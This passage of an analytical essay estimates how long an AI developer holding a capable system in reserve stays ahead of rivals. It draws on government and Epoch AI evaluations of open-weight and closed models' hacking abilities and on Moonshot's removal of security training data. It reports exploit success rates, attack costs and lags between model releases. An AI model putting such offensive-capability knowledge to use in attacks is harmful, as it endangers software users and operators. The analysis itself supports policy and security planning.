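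The other test was a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, so its overall result matched that of Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. That lag is longer than the four months on the narrow tasks.

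V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and which was not among the best hacking models even then. V4-Pro therefore lagged the best models there by more than seven months, longer than the four to seven months AISI gives as its overall result. This matters less for a hedger, since a rival can download GLM-5.2 instead.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, partly because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks, although its other networks gave broadly similar results. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a plan over so many steps. The difference matters to a hedger because trouble with long plans would hold a model back in any kind of autonomous work, while a missing hacking skill would hold it back only in hacking.

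For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The newer estimate of 4 to 7 months is evidence that followers are catching up, but it comes from two models. Both matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has ever recorded, and AISI cautions that the July results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

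### The cost of a late model

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens on the network | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| 100 million tokens on the network | Opus 4.5: about $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Average narrow task that both always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
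| Average narrow task that both always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

These are the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. The narrow tasks give the fairer comparison, because V4-Pro got less far through the network than Opus 4.5 did with the same 100 million tokens.

On tasks that both models solve reliably, a rival that waits five months for V4-Pro can do about 45 times as much work for the same money as it could with Opus 4.5. Measuring a head start only in months misses this drop in cost. A hedger that activates first but pays far more per task may not stay ahead in total work done unless its own system also gets cheaper.

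### American tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests from AISI's narrow tasks and reached the same result. CAISI combined its benchmarks into a single scale, much as the Rosetta Stone analysis did. GLM-5.2 was about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier. Across all the benchmarks, which also cover mathematics, science and software engineering, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, a model from six months earlier.

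CAISI was in much the same position as a rival that starts from a released model. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers with a general-purpose agent program. According to CAISI's (2026) summary, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. A capable organisation therefore needed at most 22 days to get the model working as an agent and test it. If a released model already has the capability that a hedger holds in reserve, a rival may need only weeks to adapt it. A rival that has to train the model further would need longer.

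Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, a month after GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together on The Last Ones and ExploitBench, and described the tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench is a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and it gives credit for partial progress. The score for leading US models comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

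| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |

K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2 on the network. Its lead on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks, because CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, and a difference of a few points may reflect how the test was set up.

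Partial credit makes K3 look closer to the leading models than it was. Its ExploitBench score was over two-fifths of theirs, but it never reached the most severe outcome on any of the 41 flaws, while they reached it on an average of 20. K3 also completed the whole network attack only once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two most reliable closed models. Completed tasks are the better measure for a hedger, because a rival whose system gets only halfway through a long task has not fielded an equivalent one.

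One success in ten is weak evidence, though, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network is also easier than a real one, since it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The two institutes gave no lag in months for K3. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

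### Why the estimates run from four to seven months

Epoch AI has a version of its Capabilities Index that covers only hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high on this index as the best closed model had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and that the best closed model had reached 171 by October. They advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

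Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months is longer than the four months that AISI and CAISI found on shorter tasks, partly because the counts stop at different points. AISI counts up to the open-weight model's release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Epoch AI counted up to October, although GLM-5.3 was already available by 17 September, when CAISI published an assessment of it. Counted AISI's way, Epoch AI's figure would be five to six months at most.

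The choice of tests probably accounts for more of it. A follower looks level with a much better leader on a benchmark that both have nearly mastered. Epoch AI found that this had happened in early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, and that newer, harder benchmarks in its hacking index showed large gaps. An index that includes these harder benchmarks should give a longer lag, as AISI's long network did.

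| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all capabilities | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7, counted to October |

All three organisations put the best open-weight model months rather than years behind the closed frontier, and AISI and CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with the same closed model despite using different tasks. CAISI and Epoch AI differ on whether open-weight models are further behind at hacking than at other things. In CAISI's results, the lag is two months shorter for hacking than for all capabilities together. In Epoch AI's, the hacking lag is two or three months longer than the four-month lag on its general index. Adding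 or subtracting a fixed number of months therefore does not reliably convert a general lag into a hacking lag.

For a reserve meant to work alone for many hours, the lag on the long network seems more relevant than the lag on narrow tasks, even though AISI has less confidence in it. The long-network estimate may already be out of date. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. That is a lag of about five months on long tasks. AISI itself thinks the gap has broadly held since July.

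The best closed models have since improved. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the most difficult one AISI has built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

### Removing hacking material from training

Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the best available test of whether a developer can publish a strong model without spreading a particular capability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. The model got steadily better at hacking as that training increased. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training (between pre-training and post-training) and in the tasks for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed that material and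 kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then used its own test to compare how well the released model and a version trained on the security material could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports other models' scores on the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
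| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what the model would otherwise have gained over K3. That slightly understates the effect, because the same improvement adds fewer percentage points when scores are near 100%. The full version solves 9.5 tasks for every one it fails, and the released version solves 4.3. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points is a tenfold change in these odds, the extra training would have added about 512 points, and the removal took away about 140 of them, or 27%.

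Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. If hacking ability had risen at a constant rate over that period, 27% of the gain would have taken about four weeks. This is only a rough estimate, since it relies on one company's result on one in-house test, but a delay of many months would be hard to reconcile with these numbers.

This is probably because much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming. The released model improved from 33.3% to 81% with the security material removed, and most of that improvement presumably came from general coding and agent training. Moonshot had already published K3's weights, which may also contain security knowledge from pre-training that the removal didn't affect. A developer that filtered its data from the beginning might reduce hacking ability further.

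Autonomy would probably be even harder to remove from a model than knowledge of software flaws. A developer can find documents about those flaws and delete them from the training data, but the ability to carry on with a long task comes from the same training that makes a coding agent worth buying. Removing that training would remove most of the product's value.

One developer's restraint also has little effect while others publish stronger models. By Moonshot's figures, a rival could recover half of the removed hacking ability by downloading V4.1-Flash.

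Moonshot's stated principle may help a hedger more than the removal itself. The company says it doesn't want open weights to push the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed a similar rule for autonomous AI, a reserve better than any public model would have no open-weight equivalent until some time after another company released a closed one. Moonshot has made no binding promise of this kind, and it judged for itself whether K3.1 Pro complied.

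## How long Claude Mythos Preview stayed ahead of open-weight models

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. By September anyone could download a Chinese model that built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview did. This is the closest real case to a developer that holds autonomous AI in reserve losing its head start.

Mythos's head start over open-weight models was probably much longer for building exploits than for finding the flaws they use. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's owner has forbidden, such as reading private files. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of Mythos separates the two skills because an attacker needs both and a model can be much better at one than at the other.

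### From Project Glasswing to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected defenders, such as Mozilla and Cloudflare, through Project Glasswing. These defenders could use up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws in important software.

Anthropic was not strictly a hedger, because its model was in restricted use from the first day. Rivals also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible, which may have shortened Anthropic's lead.

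Mythos was already running, so the technical part of the activation time was close to zero. But in June the US government banned worldwide access to it, and lifted the ban only at the end of the month (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026). A developer that needed its model during the ban would have had to wait for officials, no matter how quickly it could have switched the model on.

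Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners got access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploitation. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also used the launch to criticise restricted access, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

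The two weeks after the announcement ended on 28 August. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In Anthropic's assessment, published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

### How close GLM-5.3 came

In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

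Anthropic was assessing a competitor, however. It had warned since April that these abilities would spread to less careful developers, and a close match supports that warning. Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards against misuse. But the result also means that a free model rivals one Anthropic had treated as exceptional, which is unlikely to help its sales.

Z.ai's own figures are in some ways less favorable than Anthropic's. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the model with two closed ones on three hacking benchmarks.

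| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, successes in 869 tasks (six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

CyberGym only tests whether a model can crash a program through a known flaw, and the best models are close to the maximum score, so GLM-5.3's narrow lead there is weak evidence of greater skill. On ExploitGym, which requires a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than twice as often as GLM-5.3. But both closed models are newer than Mythos Preview, so the table compares GLM-5.3 with the frontier in August, not with the model that Anthropic restricted in April.

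Tests of whole attacks are more informative about autonomy. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the leading closed models did better. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage attacks. If the 13 scenarios come from that benchmark and each got the same number of runs, GLM-5.3 completed at most 23% of its runs, because it never completed the other ten scenarios.

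Epoch AI's hacking index also suggests that GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on the index in October, and Epoch AI had found in June that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

So GLM-5.3 probably matched Mythos Preview at building individual exploits, but not at carrying out long attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better candidate for having matched it at long attacks. AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, the modestly stronger successor that Anthropic released on 9 June.

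### The length of the head start

The table shows the time from 7 April, when Glasswing participants received the model, to each date that could reasonably count as the end of its lead.

| Possible end point | Date in 2026 | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights | 16 June | 70 | 2.3 |
| Axios reports that a closed rival has passed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks | 23 June | 77 | 2.5 |
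| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 129 | 4.2 |
| GLM-5.3's two-week delay ends | 28 August | 143 | 4.7 |
| CAISI publishes its assessment | 17 September | 163 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic publishes its assessment | 29 September | 175 | 5.7 |
| Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | 4 November | 211 | 6.9 |

Anthropic must have had the model for some time before 7 April, since Epoch AI mentions test results from an earlier internal version. Every figure therefore slightly understates Anthropic's lead. The count could also start on 9 June, because AISI compared K3.1 Pro with the newer Mythos 5 rather than the Preview. Mythos 5's lead would then be 148 days, or 4.9 months.

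Mythos's lead in hacking as a whole seems to have lasted past June, since CAISI rated GLM-5.2 only about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Some observers thought the lead was over by June. SecureWorld's *Alert* said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, and Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that open-weight progress had overtaken the dispute about restricting Mythos.

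The claim is more plausible for finding flaws alone. Epoch AI notes that, according to the start-up AISLE, even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, but the head start in finding flaws may still have been very short.

The most sensible end date for Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models in building exploits is 28 August, because a rival can use the weights without waiting for anyone to assess them. The lead in long attacks may have lasted until 4 November. These dates give a lead of 4.7 to 6.9 months, close to the four to seven months that AISI measured for earlier open-weight models.

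The lead over closed rivals was shorter. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June, eleven weeks after Glasswing began, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. For a hedger whose main rival is another leading company, that figure matters more than the lead over open-weight models.

### An earlier arrival than the trend implied

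In Epoch AI's June review, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend the hacking index has followed since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead.

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, so its expected lead over open-weight models was those seven months plus their lag behind closed models. On trend, closed models would have reached its level around November 2026, and open-weight models, with a lag of four to seven months, would have followed between March and June 2027. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval gives November 2026 as the earliest forecast. But GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's exploit test in August 2026, and K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos Preview's successor on long attacks in November.

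A large jump above the trend didn't give the developer a correspondingly long head start, though one case can't establish a rule. The trend may have become steeper after April. Z.ai also already had most of what it needed, which helped it catch up.

According to *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights only 59 days before it announced GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to build exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

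Z.ai may have started the extra training before June, so it may have taken longer than 59 days. But the company didn't need a new pre-training run, so a hedger that estimated Z.ai's build time from the cost of training from scratch would have overestimated its own head start. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had much the same starting point as Z.ai, but not its training tasks or staff.

Z.ai describes the hacking ability as emergent and writes that it developed faster than expected. Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The two accounts are a little hard to reconcile, but perhaps the training worked better than Z.ai had planned. Either way, a developer can evidently greatly improve a particular capability of an existing model within months.

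### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI found that public records for 21 notable organisations listed 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

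The number of flaws Mythos Preview found may partly reflect how much searching $100 million in credits paid for. Epoch AI can't rule out that older models would have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. On curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearer advantages over earlier models were fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, which both save work for the people who check each report.

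The figure of 10,000 counts flaws that were found, whether or not they were fixed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla used Mythos Preview and other models to find and fix an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs in Firefox. Only months earlier, AI-written bug reports had been notorious among open-source projects for wasting maintainers' time.

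A fix also takes time to reach users. Anthropic warns that users who haven't yet received a published fix now face a much larger threat, because attackers with AI no longer need scarce expertise to work out what the fix repaired. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week.

Many software vulnerabilities remained unpatched when GLM-5.3 was released, four months after Glasswing began. Z.ai ran the model on 269 software projects and reported 2,436 vulnerabilities, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the vulnerabilities were about 40 years old. The release helped defenders, who can also use GLM-5.3 to find such flaws, but it meant that attackers no longer had to wait for access.

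Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that Mythos Preview is as capable as the best human researchers, and argues that cheap discovery will erode the attacker's long-term advantage. In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Some of these may be in code that Mozilla wrote after the spring. If most are older, the first search missed many vulnerabilities, despite a strong model and a capable security team.

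Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a lead of a few weeks might have been enough for defenders. That could be true for Mozilla or Palo Alto Networks, which have the staff to act on a list of flaws. It seems much less likely for the owners of networked cameras, door-access panels and building controls, which are rarely patched, according to a commentator in SecureWorld. Some defenders also got less than the full head start because the White House reportedly stalled a wider rollout of Mythos, partly over a shortage of computing power.

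### Whether attacks followed

In tests by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 per version (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Similar attempts on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them.

The $1,000 covers only an attack with everything already set up. Including preparation and failed experiments, the Firefox work cost over $100,000, or more than $16,000 for each version. A state or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford that, but a casual hacker could not. The results came out nine weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were due, so a small team needed at most about two months to go from downloading the weights to a working attack.

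It is harder to establish whether real attackers have done the same. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued in "The cyber risk discourse is broken" that the warnings about Mythos had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and its weights had been public for over a month, yet Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. In Lambert's view, a leak would have sped up an existing rise in attacks but not caused a sudden jump.

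Attackers need time to adapt a model and victims often take months to notice a breach, so one quiet month, September, was weak evidence of safety. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier argument but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, which is a fair objection to treating the Firefox result as a forecast of mass break-ins.

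The news since then has been worse. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity Monday* that "so far in cybersecurity, the cure has been worse than the disease." They list a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at companies including the password manager 1Password, all within a few weeks. They also list outages at the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency, which they blame on rushed upgrades rather than attackers.

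Nanos and colleagues don't connect any of these breaches to GLM-5.3. Attackers rarely reveal their tools, and they could have used closed models or no AI at all. Lambert's confidence in early October looks premature, but the list isn't evidence that there would have been fewer breaches if Z.ai had kept the model's weights private.

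## Estimating how long a head start lasts

It is possible to date the end of Mythos Preview's lead because the models that ended it have come out. A hedger has to estimate its head start before that happens. It can do so in five steps:

1. Choose a test that the reserved system passes and no public model does, and write down the pass mark.
2. Measure the activation time, ideally with a trial activation.
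3. List the rival's routes to the same capability and estimate how many months each would take from today.
4. Take the shortest route and subtract the activation time.
5. Repeat with the same test whenever an important model comes out.

The last step happens often. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025.

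### Fixing the capability

The choice of test can change the estimated head start by months. DeepSeek-R1 beat several of OpenAI o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months. On the reasoning tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12 points behind on a 100-point scale, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version, 8.5 months after o1-preview. AISI found a similar spread for GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a long attack.

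A score on a general index can be too imprecise to serve as the pass mark. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Moonshot's models have gained 13.8 points a year, so they would need about seven months to cross that interval. A hedger can avoid most of this problem by using a fixed set of long, private tasks and counting how many its own system completes.

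### A worked example

The rival from the earlier examples has a flat budget and a hundredth of the training compute it needs. It can afford the run after 3.2, 2.2 or 1.0 years if algorithms improve threefold, sixfold or sixtyfold a year. Training takes another six months, so the build time by this route is 3.7, 2.7 or 1.5 years.

The rival can also wait for someone to publish suitable weights. Suppose the hedger reached the capability two months before any public model, open-weight models follow public closed ones by four months, and the rival needs one month to adapt the weights. The rival's build time is then seven months (2 + 4 + 1), much shorter than even the fastest estimate for training its own model. If the hedger needs one month to activate its AI, its head start is six months.

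After three months of holding, the weights are only three months away. The rival's build time is four months and the head start is three. After six months the weights are out, both sides need one month, and the head start is zero. In general, after t months of holding, the head start by this route is

H(t) = max(P + L − t, 0) + A − a

where P is the hedger's private lead over the first public model, L is the lag between closed and open-weight models, A is the rival's adaptation time and a is the activation time. Once the weights are out, the first term stays at zero and the head start stays at A − a. A hedger that can activate in one month while its rivals need three to adapt therefore keeps two months indefinitely, at least on this calculation.

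Training its own model is the faster route for a rival only if the rival is nearly as well equipped as the hedger. At sixfold yearly progress, the rival would need to start with about 84% of the required compute to finish within seven months. Theft could be faster than either route, but its timing is unpredictable. Stating the chance of theft separately is more useful than averaging it into the build time, because a successful theft would leave almost no head start.

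### Which inputs matter most

An extra month of P, L or A adds a month to the initial head start, and an extra month of activation time removes one. Which of these four matters most therefore depends on how uncertain each one is.

The estimates below use a private lead of 42 to 218 days. The low value is the time between 24 February, when scaling01 reports that Anthropic's staff got access to a version of Mythos Preview, and the model's announcement. The high value, from Cloutier and colleagues, is the time between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. The low and high lags are the smallest and largest that yaroslavvb found on the Artificial Analysis index up to June 2026. Adaptation takes from 22 days, the time CAISI took to get GLM-5.2 working and test it, to three months for a new training run. Activation takes from zero days, for a system already in use, to 114 days, the time between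 mid-February, when Cloutier and colleagues assume Mythos finished training, and the general release of Fable 5.

| Input | Value in the example | Range | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag (L) | 4 months | 2.2 to 9.8 months | 4.2 to 11.8 months |
| Private lead (P) | 2 months | 1.4 to 7.2 months | 5.4 to 11.2 months |
| Activation time (a) | 1 month | 0 to 3.7 months | 7 to 3.3 months |
| Adaptation time (A) | 1 month | 0.7 to 3 months | 5.7 to 8 months |
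| Yearly algorithmic gain (g) | 6-fold | 3-fold to 60-fold | 6 months throughout |

The lag matters most, closely followed by the private lead. The lag may be even less certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The developer knows when it reached the capability, but its private lead is hard to estimate because it has to guess when another company will release an equivalent, and that company may already have one.

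The twentyfold disagreement over algorithmic progress does not affect the estimated head start, because starting from an open-weight model is always faster for the rival than training from scratch. The disagreement would matter a great deal if open releases stopped.

The head start would last under three weeks if every input took its least favourable value, and 20 months if every input took its most favourable. Neither extreme is likely, but a developer that reports "six months" without a range greatly overstates how much it knows.

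### Capabilities that nobody has matched yet

A simple average of past lags includes only capabilities that open-weight models have already matched, so it often leaves out the longest lags. On 3 December 2026, for example, no open-weight model had reached Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Progress Index, so the length of that lag was still unknown.

Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that the interval has lasted at least a known number of months but its full length is unknown. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

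In an invented dataset of ten capabilities, open-weight models matched five after 3, 4, 4, 5 and 7 months, while the other five remain unmatched after 6, 6, 8, 9 and 12 months. The head starts on the matched five averaged 4.6 months, but those on the unmatched five have all lasted longer than that already. Counting the unmatched five as if they were matched today raises the average to 6.4 months, which is still too low because those head starts have not ended.

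The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Causal inference with staggered entries and effects that change over calendar time* (2026) credits to a 1958 paper by Kaplan and Meier (not Anthropic's Kaplan). At each time when a match occurs, one takes the capabilities still under observation, finds the share that remain unmatched, and multiplies the shares together:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

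Here S(t) is the estimated share of capabilities still unmatched after t months, n is the number under observation just before each match, and d is the number matched at that time.

| Months since a closed model reached it | Under observation (n) | Matched (d) | Share still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 90% × 7/9 = 70% |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 70% × 6/7 = 60% |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 60% × 3/4 = 45% |

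The two capabilities that have gone unmatched for six months count towards the first three rows but not the later ones, because nobody knows yet whether they will be matched in month seven. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (2026) applies the same rule in a small medical example, where cases that leave at time 2 still count when an event occurs at time 1.5.

The median lag is seven months, the point at which the unmatched share first falls below half. Setting L to this median in the worked example gives a head start of nine months, compared with 6.6 months if L is the average lag of the matched cases.

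The estimator can't give a mean lag for these data because its curve ends at 45% instead of reaching zero. *Leveraging External Controls for Treatment Switching in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) notes that this happens when the last observations are censored. The area under the curve up to month 12 shows only that the estimated mean is at least eight months.

The curve can also be used to update the estimate as time passes. If a closed model with the capability came out just over four months ago and no open-weight model has matched it, the chance that it stays unmatched past month seven is 45/70, or 64%.

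With only ten cases, though, the 95% interval around the final 45% runs from about 11% to 79%, and even that assumes the cases are independent. They often aren't, because one strong release can match several capabilities on the same day.

Older cases also dominate the later part of the curve. A capability unmatched for 12 months must have appeared at least a year ago, when followers may have been slower or faster than they are now. *Causal inference with staggered entries and effects that change over calendar time* addresses this problem in studies that people join at different dates. The rate at month m can be estimated only from people who joined at least m months before the data end, so applying it to people who joined later requires an assumption about how conditions have changed.

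The 2026 comparison of public and private benchmarks instead dated each interval to the open-weight release that ended it, so excluding unmatched capabilities does not bias its comparison of recent lags with older ones. But this lag still measures how long ago a newly matched capability first appeared, and a hedger needs to know how long a new capability will take to be matched.

### What the calculation can miss

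When a model jumps ahead of the trend, past lags are a poor guide to how long its head start will last. Based on Epoch AI's hacking trend and the usual lag, open-weight models should have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, but they took only about five to seven.

How long a head start lasts probably depends on what caused the jump in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether Mythos Preview improved so quickly because it was larger than earlier Claude models, in which case later progress might slow again. A rival with little compute would struggle to copy a gain that came from size, but could copy a training method once it knew about it. Z.ai used post-training alone to match Mythos at building exploits, so at least that part of the jump did not require a new, larger base model.

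Developers could also stop releasing open-weight models, though companies have changed their release policies in both directions. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has moved towards closed releases and Meta reportedly discussed abandoning an open-weight model, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1.

If every developer stopped before publishing a model as capable as the reserve, the rival in the worked example would have to train its own. The head start would rise from six months to 31 at sixfold algorithmic progress, 17 at sixtyfold, or 44 at threefold. It would be shorter if the rival could build on weights that are already public. Even a 10% chance of such a halt raises the average head start from 6 to 8.5 months, but a hedger that planned around that average would be too optimistic nine times out of ten, because the head start would still most likely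 be six months.

AI that speeds up research can shorten a head start even if it helps leaders and followers equally. Suppose all developers progress twice as fast. Another company then releases an equivalent closed model after one month instead of two, and open-weight models follow two months later instead of four, so the hedger's head start falls from six months to three. In practice it may shrink less, since a follower still has to complete a training run.

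Epoch AI thinks AI-assisted research could favour companies with more compute, because they can run more copies of the best models. This would widen the gap at the frontier and give a longer head start to systems that the hedger sets aside later, but it wouldn't help the one already in reserve.

The activation time may be the least tested number in the estimate, because a hedger that has never switched its system on has only a planned figure. If the plan allows one month but activation takes four, the initial head start is three months instead of six, and it is gone after three months of holding the system in reserve.

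Besides the weights, the hedger needs scaffolding and enough computing power to run the model, according to Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. The article's rough guess is that a model with 8 trillion parameters needs about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, costing some $10,000 a day. A state or large company could afford that, but the chips have to be available when the hedger needs them.

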